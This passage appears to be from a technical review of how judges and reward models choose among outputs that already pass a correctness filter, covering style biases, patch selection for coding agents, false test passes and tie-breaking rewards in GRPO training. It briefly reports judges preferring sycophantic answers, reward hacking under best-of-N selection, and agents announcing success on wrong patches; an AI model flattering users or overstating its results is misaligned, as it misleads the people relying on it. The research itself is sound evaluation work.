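A preference for lists is a fault only if lists don't help the reader. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tests this by comparing the preferences of judges and people on the same pairs of answers. It covers five features: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

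For each pair, a language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. The pair consisted of these two rewrites, rather than the original and one rewrite, so that both answers would have any side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and their majority vote decided the result. The judges being tested were four reward models trained on the same dataset and three commercial language models.

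On average, the judges disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The reward models did worst on vagueness and jargon, where they disagreed with people more than half the time. The commercial models chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time.

The models' strongest preference was for answers with lists, which they chose 89.5% of the time. People shared this preference, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. The reward models' preference for longer answers was much weaker, at 60.1% in the headline results, but it conflicted with human choices more often. The size of a preference is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does.

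The 39.4% figure probably overstates the harm to a tie-break. People could call a pair a tie, but the disagreement formula depends only on whether the majority preferred the exaggerated version. If people saw no difference, a judge counted as wrong if it chose the exaggerated answer and right if it chose the plainer one, even though either choice would have been acceptable.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked at 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers contained a list, annotators had chosen the one with the list 65.5% of the time. For jargon, it was 54.4%, barely a preference. On the rewritten pairs, the presence of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. The reward model had turned slight tendencies in its data into much stronger preferences, some of which people didn't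 share.

### Style against correctness

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) measured how style interferes with judging correctness. They collected right and wrong answers to 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, safety, mathematics and code. GPT-4o wrote most of both the right and the wrong answers, so a judge could rarely succeed just by recognising the stronger model's writing.

They then produced each answer in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. Pairing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine pairs. The judge's "normal" score is its accuracy on the three pairs whose styles match. Its "easy" score is its accuracy on the three pairs where the right answer has the more elaborate style, and its "hard" score is its accuracy on the three where the wrong answer does.

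A factual error can have little effect on a reward model's score. In one example, a short, correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which made the explanation wrong, lowered the score by only 0.01, to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66, which is 0.19 higher than the short wrong answer.

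In 2024, state-of-the-art reward models averaged 46.6% on the hard pairings, which is worse than guessing. More recent results vary. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, an older open model, on a popular open dataset. It scored 87.6% on the easy pairings, 70.6% on the normal ones and 42.4% on the hard ones. They say that a 2026 series of reward models, trained on 26 million carefully selected preference pairs, best resists length and formatting bias. So the weakness can be avoided, but standard training on standard data still produces it.

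### Why close pairs are the most exposed

RM-Bench always compares a right answer with a wrong one, which a correctness filter would have removed. Its three scores can still give a rough estimate of how the judge would break a tie. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the scores a judge gives two answers corresponds to the log-odds of choosing one over the other, which is the logarithm of the ratio of their chances. For Wang and colleagues' model, the log-odds of choosing the right answer are about 1.96 on easy pairings, 0.88 on normal ones and −0.31 on hard ones.

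Correctness alone therefore contributes about 0.9, and a more elaborate style adds or subtracts about 1.1. If both answers are right, only the style effect remains, and the model would choose the more elaborate answer about 75% of the time, since σ(1.1) is 0.75. This estimate is approximate because the scores average over very different prompts and over both small and large differences in style. But the style effect is about the same size in both directions, as the formula predicts.

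The same calculation shows why style matters more as the quality gap shrinks. The table gives the chance that a judge with a style bonus of 1.1 chooses the better of two answers when the worse one has the elaborate style and when the better one does.

| Quality gap (log-odds) | Worse answer is elaborate | Better answer is elaborate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a tie) | 25% | 75% | 50 points |
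| 1 | 48% | 89% | 42 points |
| 2 | 71% | 96% | 25 points |
| 3 | 87% | 98% | 11 points |

The two answers in the first row are equally good, so its percentages refer to one of them. The bonus is the same in every row, and only the strength of the competing evidence changes.

Answer order also affects close pairs most if a judge comparing two answers side by side adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of whichever comes first. Reward models that score each answer separately avoid this problem. A judge's preference for its own writing or for typical phrasing would also affect close pairs most.

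People also find close pairs hard. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals from 1 to 5. They agreed more when the comparison was limited to proposals at least two points apart. Part of a judge's poor record on close pairs may therefore come from disagreement among people about which answer is better.

### Frontier models as judges of research proposals

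TASTE tests much stronger judges than most of those above. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write research proposals, then asked researchers to score them, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. Estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before the discussion and 68% among revised preferences held with strong confidence. It rose to 77% on the final 92 pairs of proposals, which included only those whose scores differed by at least two points.

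The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near 50%, so their very good results on general tests of agents have evidently not carried over to this kind of judgement. Almost all models scored within two standard deviations of chance. With so few pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so TASTE can't rank the models reliably.

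These pairs differ from an approved pool because no filter had accepted the proposals, and Baig and colleagues deliberately kept pairs with a clear difference in merit. Such wide gaps should make the choice easier than a typical tie-break, which makes the low scores more worrying. But a judge may find it easier to tell which of two correct patches is more readable than to compare research proposals, whose merit depends on guesses about what will work.

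The models did better when the two proposals came from different prompts. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 such pairs. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals answered the same prompt, models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it. A tie-break always compares outputs for the same prompt, and the filter may already have checked that they meet the request, so a judge with this habit would focus on the least useful difference.

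### Swapping the order and allowing ties

The simplest way to correct for order bias is to run each comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time. If the judge outputs probabilities, averaging each answer's log-odds across the two runs exactly cancels a fixed order bonus. If it outputs only a winner, the system can accept the verdict when both runs agree and choose at random when they don't.

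A judge with an order bonus of 1 chooses the first answer in 73% of true ties. If it judges each tied pair in both orders and its two verdicts are independent, they agree in only 39% of pairs, and each answer wins equally often. The system settles the other 61% at random, so order no longer affects the result. Judging both orders doubles the number of calls, from 120 to 240 when comparing every pair in a pool of sixteen. It also doesn't correct for bias toward length or formatting, because these are the same in either order.

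A judge can also be allowed to declare a tie, which the system then breaks at random. The equivalent for a reward model is a minimum lead in score that an answer needs to win. In the Schrödinger's cat example, with a minimum lead of 0.05, the two short answers, which scored 4.48 and 4.47, would count as tied, but the longer answer would still win. Preventing that would take a minimum above 0.18, and the system would then also ignore real differences in quality that produced a smaller lead.

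Declaring too many ties discards information. Landesberg's GPT-5 judge gave both answers the same score in two-thirds of pairs, yet it captured much more of the possible gain when it compared answers directly. A tie is most useful when the judge still can't distinguish two answers after comparing them directly in both orders.

### Training on ties

Reward models can also learn from ties directly. Liu, Ge and Zhu worked out what happens if people would call some pairs ties but the dataset forces them to pick a winner, which they do by tossing a coin. Using Rao and Kupper's model of ties, they found that a reward model trained with the ordinary formula learns

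learned gap = true gap + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−true gap)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−true gap))]

where θ controls how often people see a tie. With θ = 3, a true gap of 0.5 becomes 0.38 and a true gap of 2 becomes 1.61. The coin tosses make real differences look smaller than they are.

Shrinking the learned gaps can change which answer wins a tie-break if the reward model also has a style bias. For example, if the better answer's lead falls from 0.5 to 0.38 while a worse but longer answer still gets a length bonus of 0.45, the longer answer now wins. With unlimited data and no such bias or other errors, the ranking stays the same because the learned gap always rises with the true gap, so best-of-N picks the same answer as before.

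Liu, Ge and Zhu correct for the shrinkage by subtracting the known distortion during training. They also had open language models label ties in an existing dataset, and models fine-tuned with the tie-aware formula beat those fine-tuned with the ordinary one. They could not repeat the test with human judgements because human-labelled datasets with ties were too scarce, so the improvement partly reflects agreement with other language models.

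### Controlling for length

Length control estimates how much a judge's score depends on length and subtracts that amount. For the judge in the linear model, whose scores correlated at 0.3 with quality and 0.6 with length, removing the length term raises the correlation with quality to 0.375. This increases the quality gain from choosing among sixteen answers from 0.53 to 0.66 standard deviations, and the chosen answers no longer tend to exceed the average length.

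That calculation assumes that length and quality are unrelated. If longer approved answers tend to be better, subtracting the length term removes useful information. With these numbers, the correction does harm once the correlation between length and quality exceeds about 0.14. If that correlation is 0.5, the correction lowers the judge's correlation with quality from 0.55 to 0.375.

A developer therefore needs to know how length relates to quality among approved answers before correcting for length. The same is true of lists, because people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study mostly liked them. Having people score a small sample of approved answers would help settle this for a particular task.

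### Retraining reward models to ignore style

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct reward models by adding counterexamples to their training data. They took pairs in which neither answer showed a particular feature that biases reward models, had GPT-4o exaggerate that feature in the rejected answer, and trained the models to prefer the chosen answer over the altered one. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, hardly changed.

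Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute both increases to overcorrection, since the models had not favoured either feature more than people did. The design of the new pairs may also contribute, because the exaggerated answer was always the one that people had already rejected. The model could therefore learn to treat lists as a sign of a bad answer, although the aim was to make it indifferent to them.

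Removing examples that contain the feature is less effective. After Zhang and colleagues removed every training example with bold text, their reward model still chose bold text 57.5% of the time. They also found that this filtering discards a large share of the data and produces a weaker model.

Wang and colleagues kept all the training pairs but reweighted them. They estimated how giving a pair more weight would affect the reward model's errors on each part of RM-Bench. They then used these estimates to calculate weights that should improve results on the hard pairings and worsen them on the easy ones, and retrained the model from scratch. They call this method patterning.

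Accuracy on the hard pairings rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while accuracy on the easy ones fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, so the average hardly changed. This is roughly what one would expect if the model relied less on style, because style had been leading it to the right answer on the easy pairings. By the same rough calculation as before, its chance of choosing the more elaborate of two equally good answers would fall from about 75% to 59%.

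A second version of the method set separate targets for chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety prompt. It gained 10.2 percentage points on the hard pairings and 1.7 overall, but lost 4.3 on RewardBench 2, while the first version lost 1.4. Wang and colleagues compare these results with SteerRM, a method that changes a reward model's internal features without retraining it. In its main tests, SteerRM gained at most 10.3 points on the hard pairings, using a different reward model.

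Patterning used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to measure the improvement, so the gain there may be larger than it would be on biases that RM-Bench doesn't cover. The small losses on RewardBench 2 are a better guide to the method's wider effects. On RM-Bench itself, the first version also became much worse at recognising good answers to harmless questions that sound dangerous. Wang and colleagues traced most of the damage to a small class of training pairs, and confirmed this by removing them.

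## Choosing one passing output at answer time

A system that makes many attempts at a task usually has to return one of them. Researchers have studied this choice most closely in coding agents. Most of these experiments measure only whether the chosen patch is correct. They show how well a judge avoids wrong patches that the tests missed, but provide little evidence about how it chooses among correct ones.

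### Breaking ties between patches

The R2E-Gym experiment comes closest to testing a tie-break directly. Jain and colleagues had their agent make 26 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source software projects. A patch counted as correct if it passed the benchmark's hidden tests, which the system could not use when choosing. At least one of the 26 patches was correct for 64.4% of issues, which is the highest score any selection method could reach.

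The system ran regression tests to check that a patch had not broken existing behaviour, and a second agent wrote new tests for the bug itself. Each patch earned a point for every new test it passed, but scored zero if another patch did better on the regression tests.

The judge was a language model with 14 billion parameters. Jain and colleagues trained it on 5,700 attempts, half of them successful, to answer yes or no to whether an attempt had worked. Its score was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The system then calculated

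combined score = test score + judge score, if the judge score is among the top n

combined score = −∞, otherwise

Test scores are whole numbers and the judge's score lies between 0 and 1, so when the two are added, the judge decides only between patches with equal test scores. For example, a patch that passes eight new tests and gets 0.2 from the judge totals 8.2, which beats the 7.95 of a patch that passes seven and gets 0.95. But the top-n condition lets the judge exclude a patch regardless of its test score, so the full system doesn't use the judge only to break ties. Jain and colleagues also ran a version without that condition.

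| Selection method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no selection | 34.4% |
| Judge alone | 42.8% |
| Tests alone | 43.7% |
| Regression tests and judge | 47.4% |
| All tests, judge only breaks ties | 49.8% |
| All tests and judge, with the top-n condition | 51.0% |
| Perfect selection | 64.4% |

Selecting by tests alone is the closest comparison here to breaking ties at random, because tied patches have the same score. Letting the judge break those ties raised the share of problems solved from 43.7% to 49.8%, or about 30 more problems out of 500. The top-n condition added another six. The judge and the tests were about equally accurate on their own, so the large gain from combining them suggests that they tended to make different mistakes.

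These scores are now out of date. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 passes the hidden tests on 85.0% of the same problems without any selection. The comparison still shows that a judge no better than the tests can raise the score considerably when it only breaks their ties. All of that gain came from avoiding wrong patches, so a judge that always chose the least readable correct patch would have scored just as well.

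### Confident commentary as evidence

Choosing outputs with Jain and colleagues' judge solved 5.2 percentage points more problems when the judge could read the agent's trajectory, the full record of its work, even though the agent's confident remarks could mislead the judge.

A judge that relies on agents' claims of success can still help, provided that agents make those claims more often when they are right. Suppose half the tied patches are correct, and the agent claims success in 80% of the correct attempts and 50% of the wrong ones. Picking at random among the attempts that claim success gives a correct patch 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a random tie-break. However, every wrong patch the judge picks will then come with a claim of success, which could make the error harder for a user to notice.

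An agent's announcement of success may be a less useful cue after filtering. An agent that runs some tests and sees them pass will sound equally confident whether its patch is right or the tests are inadequate. If 80% of wrong patches in the approved pool also come with an announcement, the cue doesn't help the judge tell them from correct ones. But the trajectory also contains commands and their output, so tone may not explain all of the 5.2 points that the judge lost without the trajectory.

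*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* withheld the trajectory from its judges to avoid this problem. A capable judge can evidently beat a random choice without the agent's account of its own work. GPT-5, given only the issue and each patch, chose among 16 attempts by Qwen3-Coder. Its choices solved 50.2% of problems, compared with 39.6% for random choices and 49.0% for choices based on generated tests. The result rose to 54.2% when another model first explored the project and wrote a checklist for GPT-5 to apply.

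### Restricting what a judge can overrule

Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) argue in *When the Judge Should Not Decide* that a judge's authority matters more than its accuracy. In their view, even a judge with a 60% agreement rate is harmless if it can only break ties among admissible answers. They tested the same 7-billion-parameter judge with full authority and with restricted authority.

When the judge had full authority, it chose one of four answers to a question. Under the restricted rule, the system returned the most common answer by default. The judge's choice could replace it only if that choice appeared word for word in the retrieved documents and the most common answer did not. If neither appeared there, the system could use a separately derived answer that did.

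On 30 questions, the judge got three right when it had full authority over the choice, majority voting got six and the restricted rule got eight. The restricted rule kept the majority answer on 22 questions and never replaced a right answer with a wrong one. On a larger set of 300 questions, restricting the judge raised accuracy from 15.7% to 17.3%, a gain of only five questions.

These results support limiting a judge's power, but they are weak evidence that tie-breaking is harmless. When both answers appeared in the documents, the majority answer won, so the judge did not break the tie. In a third test, on 500 arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from 56.8% to 58.2%, but the restricted rule there didn't use the judge's preference. The experiments measured only whether answers matched the expected ones, so they couldn't detect a preference for length or style.

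### How often tests accept wrong code

In R2E-Gym, ties often included wrong patches because few of the generated tests separated right patches from wrong ones. Many tests did not reproduce the bug, and many others failed even on the correct patch.

For a small share of problems, up to 10% of the generated tests passed wrong patches and failed right ones. If one test in ten does this, a wrong patch might pass all ten and a right one only nine. A judge that only breaks ties can't reverse that result. Jain and colleagues think the top-n condition helped because it could remove such a wrong patch before the tests ranked it. The condition can also remove a right patch, so the gain of six problems is the net effect.

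Improving the tests helped more than enlarging the pool of attempts. In one comparison, going from 16 attempts to 21 raised the share of solved problems from 47.6% to 48.4%, while five more runs of the test-writing agent raised it to 49.3% and usually cost less.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied what happens when a system simply tries again until some code passes. They used the ordinary tests for two sets of short programming problems as the filter, and much larger test suites to find out which passing programs were really correct. If each attempt at a problem has a probability p of being right and f of being a false pass, the program that this method eventually returns is right with probability

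p / (p + f)

With p at 30% and f at 10%, this is 75% however many attempts the system makes. Weaker models had more false passes, and some would not have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited attempts.

When problems vary in difficulty, extra attempts can make the average passing program less likely to be correct. Easy problems produce a pass within a few attempts, so later passes come mostly from hard problems, where false passes are more common. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1 and a false pass a penalty of up to 8. With a penalty of 4, returning a program is worthwhile only if it has more than an 80% chance of being right. At that penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even though the calculation treated computing as free.

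That experiment had no judge. By the odds rule given earlier for false passes, a judge can exceed the p / (p + f) limit if it favours correct programs among those that pass. In the same paper, false passes followed instructions about naming, comments and length less well than correct programs did, so a judge that rewards tidy code could pick correct programs more often without assessing correctness. The models were from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may write wrong code just as neatly.

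More recent measurements of false passes vary widely. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) submitted 216 passing patches for contest problems to LeetCode, a programming site that has its own extensive tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review, describes an audit of 877 passing patches from SWE-bench Verified. The auditors ran all the projects' available tests, then generated inputs on which a patch behaved differently from the reference patch, the fix that the project's developers had adopted. Ma and colleagues had a language model write tests to find such differences in Claude Opus 4.8's passing patches.

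| Source | Stricter check | Passing patches affected |
|---|---|---|
| *Precise Debugging Benchmark* | LeetCode's official tests | 4 of 216 (1.9%) |
| *Patch correctness in automated program repair* | All available developer tests | 68 of 877 (7.8%) |
| *Patch correctness in automated program repair* | Generated comparisons with the reference patch | 260 of 877 (29.6%) |
| Ma and colleagues | Adversarial comparisons with the reference patch | 134 of 425 (31.5%) |

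The last row is recalculated. Ma and colleagues say that the audit overturned 26.8% of passing patches, but the pass rate over all 500 problems fell by 26.8 percentage points, from 85.0% to 58.2%.

A patch that behaves differently from the reference patch is not always wrong. The 877-patch audit examined 77 of the patches that behaved differently and judged 22 wrong, 4 right and 51 undecidable. If that sample was representative, between 8% and 28% of all 877 patches were wrong. The range is wide mainly because bug reports often don't specify what the software should do in unusual cases.

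The figure from LeetCode is probably low because contest problems specify the required behaviour more exactly and have tests designed to catch wrong solutions. *SWE-ABS* (2026) finds that some tests for real projects never run the code that the patch affects, while others run it but check only superficial behaviour.

Generated tests are usually required to fail on the buggy program and pass on the reference patch. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 82,579 candidate patches to show that this standard is too weak, because tests that meet it can still accept wrong patches or reject correct ones.

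Formal specifications, which state mathematically what a program must do, can close much of the gap if they are correct. When Ma and colleagues supplied correct ones, Claude Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests on about 95% of problems, and almost all of those solutions also passed formal verification. Specifications that the model wrote itself brought no improvement. Only 56% of them passed an audit, and the rest usually failed because they covered too little of the required behaviour. Until models can write reliable specifications, the passing patches a judge chooses among will usually include some wrong ones.

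### When every candidate passes

Strong models increasingly produce sets of outputs that are all correct. In *JURIST*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small judge to choose among four solutions to each of 131 programming problems. All four solutions passed on 63.4% of the problems. On the roughly 31 problems with both passing and failing solutions, the judge chose a passing one 90.2% of the time, compared with 53.2% for a random choice.

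The judge chose among unfiltered solutions. If the tests had been available beforehand, they would have done the task on which the judge scored 90.2%. The judge would then only have chosen which passing solution to return, and accuracy cannot measure that choice.

Two judges with similar accuracy may also return different outputs. In *FunDM* (2026), a judge chose among coding attempts on 100 tasks, each with both passing and failing attempts. It chose a passing attempt on 74 tasks, compared with an expected 54.9 for random choice. Smaller models trained to imitate the judge chose passing attempts at similar rates, but they picked a different attempt from the judge on 60 to 69 of the tasks. If a developer replaced the judge with one of these cheaper models, accuracy would change little, but users would receive different code on most tasks.

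Choosing at random is a practical alternative. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a language model accepts or rejects each solution separately, and the system picks at random among those with the most acceptances. With 64 solutions per problem, this method solved 82.6% of problems on one coding benchmark. Perfect selection from the same solutions would have solved 86.3%, so a better tie-break could have added at most 3.7 percentage points. A judge might still have found clearer or faster code, but the benchmark did not measure clarity or speed.

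Many coding systems instead submit the most common patch. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* describes one, Agentless, that first removes formatting differences so that equivalent patches are counted together. Choosing by frequency avoids a judge's preferences about formatting, but it favours whatever solution the coding model tends to produce, even if that solution is wrong.

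The checklist experiment offers some evidence about how a judge treats patches that pass. Correct patches mostly scored well, but lost points for changing more code than necessary. GPT-5 reviewed the checklist's objections on 100 problems. Where a patch passed the benchmark's tests but scored below 0.7 on the checklist, GPT-5 considered 54% of the objections useful, such as those identifying a missed root cause or an unhandled case, and the other 46% redundant, too prescriptive or mistaken.

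A tie-break based on those scores would therefore depend almost equally on real problems and arbitrary demands. GPT-5 applied the checklist, and people might have divided the objections differently.

### Checking outputs in the judge's order

Running every test on every candidate can take a lot of compute. An alternative is to have the judge rank the candidates, then test them in that order and return the first one that passes. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) analyses how to do this with the least compute.

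If generating and scoring a candidate costs 1 unit and checking it costs 10, the total is

cost = candidates generated + 10 × candidates checked

Suppose a judge gives high scores to half the candidates, and 60% of the high-scoring candidates would pass the check, compared with 10% of the others. The best policy is then to check only the high-scoring ones. Each new candidate takes 6 units on average and has a 30% chance of being checked and passing, so finding an answer takes 20 units on average. Checking every candidate would take about 31. If the two pass rates were reversed, checking only the high-scoring candidates would take 120 units, six times as many, but the system would still return only an answer that passed.

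A real system doesn't know these percentages in advance. Dughmi and colleagues' method starts with a few candidates and checks, then increases both until something passes. They prove that its expected cost is at most 154 times that of the best policy with full knowledge, as long as candidates with higher scores are at least as likely to pass as those with lower scores. They also show that without some assumption connecting scores to passing, no method can guarantee a fixed multiple that holds no matter how much checking costs.

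The method did far better in practice than that limit suggests. On mathematics and programming problems with at least one correct candidate, it always found one. To always succeed, a fixed policy needed at least 2.9 times the resources on the mathematics problems and 5.5 times on the programming problems. With the same resources as the method, the best fixed policy succeeded in 74.4% of mathematics trials and 88.0% of programming trials.

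Checking candidates in the judge's order protects correctness only as far as the check is reliable. The judge's biases also still affect the final choice, because for a given set of candidates, the first to pass in the judge's order is the one the judge would have chosen after filtering. If the judge favours long answers or a certain kind of false pass, it will favour them whether it ranks the candidates before or after the check.

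Stopping early limits the effect, because the pool may stay small. With the figures above, the method generates eight candidates in its first round. If all eight would pass, the system checks the one the judge scores highest and returns it, so the judge has chosen from only eight. In the linear model, if the judge's scores correlate at 0.6 with length, that answer would be about 0.85 standard deviations longer than average, compared with 1.06 for a pool of sixteen.

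### Limiting selection pressure

The simplest way to keep a judge's preferences from influencing the choice too much is to give it fewer outputs to choose from. R2E-Gym provides some evidence on the effect of pool size, from pools that tests had helped to narrow. The full system solved 49.4% of problems with 16 attempts and 51.0% with 26, so correctness was still improving as the pool grew. Jain and colleagues did not measure whether readability or other aspects of quality also improved, or whether the chosen patches became longer.

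Another option is soft selection, which picks an output at random, commonly with probability proportional to exp(β × score). With two outputs one point apart, the higher-scoring one wins 62% of the time when β is 0.5 and 99% when β is 5. In the robot experiments in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models*, some settings raised the rate of safe task completion by 8 or 9 percentage points from 43.8%, but setting β to 0.5 lost most of that gain.

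Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, a procedure for finding the best selection strength. Such tuning needs some measurement of true quality, which a developer lacks if the filter checks only correctness. Neither the robot experiments nor Khalaf and colleagues' tests applied soft selection to outputs that had already passed a correctness filter.

*From Curiosity to Caution* takes a different approach, known as pessimism, which lowers the scores of unusual outputs. The researchers train a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The network makes larger errors on unfamiliar answers, and the system subtracts a multiple of that error:

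adjusted score = reward model's score − λ × prediction error

The tests used up to 512 answers per problem from a small Llama model. On school mathematics problems, ordinary best-of-N reached 79.3% accuracy and then fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at 512. On BigBench-Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning problems, the ordinary method fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The combined score ended higher, at 11.0%, but choosing the most familiar answer without the reward model gave 22.1%, so using the reward model clearly reduced accuracy on these problems.

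An earlier method by Audrey Huang and colleagues keeps the selected outputs statistically close to the model's usual ones. According to *From Curiosity to Caution*, this prevents the decline in large pools but is so conservative that it rarely beats ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen pool size.

None of the pessimism experiments filtered for correctness first. In one example, the answer the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long and wrong, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. A filter that compared final answers would have removed it. Much of the measured benefit may therefore come from demoting wrong answers that a correctness check would already have excluded.

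The penalty could still stop a judge from choosing a bizarre or bloated output from among the correct ones. But it counts against all unfamiliar answers, including unusually good ones. If most of the sixteen approved patches rewrite half a module and one fixes the bug in four lines, the short patch may lose points.

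## Tie-breaking rewards in reinforcement learning

When a judge's scores serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, its preference on one prompt can affect outputs on many others. The size of the effect depends on how the training method turns rewards into updates. One widely used method gives even a tiny tie-breaking bonus full weight when every output passes the filter.

### How group-relative training works

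The method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the model writes a group of outputs, often eight or sixteen, and each output gets a reward. GRPO then calculates each output's advantage, the number that tells the update how strongly to encourage or discourage it:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

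The update makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and outputs with negative advantages less likely. Subtracting the mean compares each output with the model's other attempts at the same prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation puts the advantages for all prompts on a common scale.

If correctness is the only reward, a passing output gets 1 and a failing one gets 0. In a group of two passes and two failures, the passes have an advantage of +0.87 and the failures −0.87. If all four pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Developers often add a judge's score so that the model can still learn from these all-pass groups.

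### Why a small bonus can get full weight

Suppose a judge adds 0.01 to the reward of some passing outputs and subtracts 0.01 from others. The table shows what GRPO does with these adjustments in a mixed group and in an all-pass group.

| Group | Rewards | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of four pass | 1.01, 0.99, 0, 0 | 0.577 | +0.88, +0.85, −0.87, −0.87 |
| All four pass | 1.01, 0.99, 1.01, 0.99 | 0.0115 | +0.87, −0.87, +0.87, −0.87 |

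In the mixed group, the two passing outputs differ by 0.035 in advantage, so training encourages them almost equally. In the all-pass group, the same difference in reward produces an advantage difference of 1.73, fifty times as large. Training then discourages two correct outputs as strongly as it discourages the wrong ones in the mixed group.

Shrinking the bonus doesn't help. With bonuses of 0.001, the advantages in the all-pass group are still +0.87 and −0.87, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the bonuses. The difference in advantage in the mixed group falls to 0.0035, so the judge's opinion now affects advantages five hundred times as much in the all-pass group as in the mixed group.

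Gwak and Ritter (2026) derive the general result in Appendix B.2.1 of *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*. They had no reference answers during this training, so they gave +1 to answers that matched the group's most common answer and −1 to the rest. Each matching answer also got λ·b, where b is the judge's bonus and λ sets its size. When all the answers match,

advantage = λ(b − b̄) / (λ·s + ε) = (b − b̄) / (s + ε/λ)

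Here b̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the bonuses, and ε is a constant of one millionth that prevents division by zero. The size setting λ appears only in ε/λ, which is negligible in practice. In the example above, the advantages would halve only if the bonuses fell below a millionth.

A formula from Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, covers mixed groups as well. If R is the correctness reward and S is the added score, then

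advantage = [(R − mean R) + λ(S − mean S)] / √(Var R + λ²·Var S + 2λ·Cov(R, S))

In a mixed group, the variance of R makes up most of the denominator, so a small λ keeps the judge's influence small. In an all-pass group, R doesn't vary, so the formula reduces to S minus its mean, divided by its standard deviation.

The difference in advantage between passing outputs jumps once every output in the group passes. In a group of eight with seven passes, a reward difference of 0.02 between two passing outputs becomes an advantage difference of about 0.06. If the eighth output also passes, and the bonuses split evenly between +0.01 and −0.01, the advantage difference is 1.87.

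### What happens as the model improves

All-pass groups become more common as a model gets better at its training problems. If attempts are independent and the model solves a problem half the time, only 0.4% of groups of eight are all-pass. The share is 17% at a pass rate of 80%, 43% at 90%, 66% at 95% and 92% at 99%.

When correctness is the only reward, these groups have no effect on the model. With a tie-break, each has advantages as large overall as those of a mixed group. So at a pass rate of 95%, about two-thirds of the sum of squared advantages comes from groups in which only the judge's scores differ. Gwak and Ritter caution that the change to the model also depends on other parts of the training method, such as its limits on each update.

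Tie-breaking rewards help if the judge's scores reflect residual quality, because the model then learns from prompts that would otherwise provide no training signal. In the linear model, the judge's scores correlate at 0.3 with quality and 0.6 with length, and the advantage in an all-pass group is the standardised score. An output one standard deviation better than average therefore has an expected advantage of 0.3, and one a standard deviation longer than average has an expected advantage of 0.6. Training applies these preferences repeatedly, so the total shift can exceed the limit on one round of selection.

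Better results with a tie-breaking bonus do not prove that the judge chose well, because any variation in reward makes all-pass groups active. Gwak and Ritter propose a control that shuffles the bonuses among the matching answers in each group. Shuffling keeps the same set of advantages but removes their connection to the answers' content, so it is the training equivalent of a random tie-break. Their own online runs instead used independent random scores as the control, and the best judge's gain over it was too small to rule out chance.

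### Separate bands for passes and failures

The most detailed experiment on combining a filter with a reward model is HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), the method that Tao and colleagues developed at Meta. HERO splits each group into accepted and rejected outputs, then rescales the reward model's scores separately within each part:

accepted: reward = 1 − β + 2β × (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest + ε)

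rejected: reward = −α + 2α × (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest + ε)

"Lowest" and "highest" refer to scores in the same part of the group. For problems that are easy to check, α and β are both 0.05, so accepted outputs get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05, rejected ones get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and no rejected output can outscore an accepted one.

This rescaling stretches small gaps between scores to the full width of the band. Accepted outputs with scores of 3.00, 3.01 and 3.02 get rewards of 0.95, 1.00 and 1.05, and so do outputs with scores of 1, 3 and 5. The rewards therefore don't reflect how far apart the original scores were. If the two replies about outdoor running had been the only accepted outputs in a group, the 0.003 gap between their scores would have become a reward gap of nearly 0.1, provided ε was tiny.

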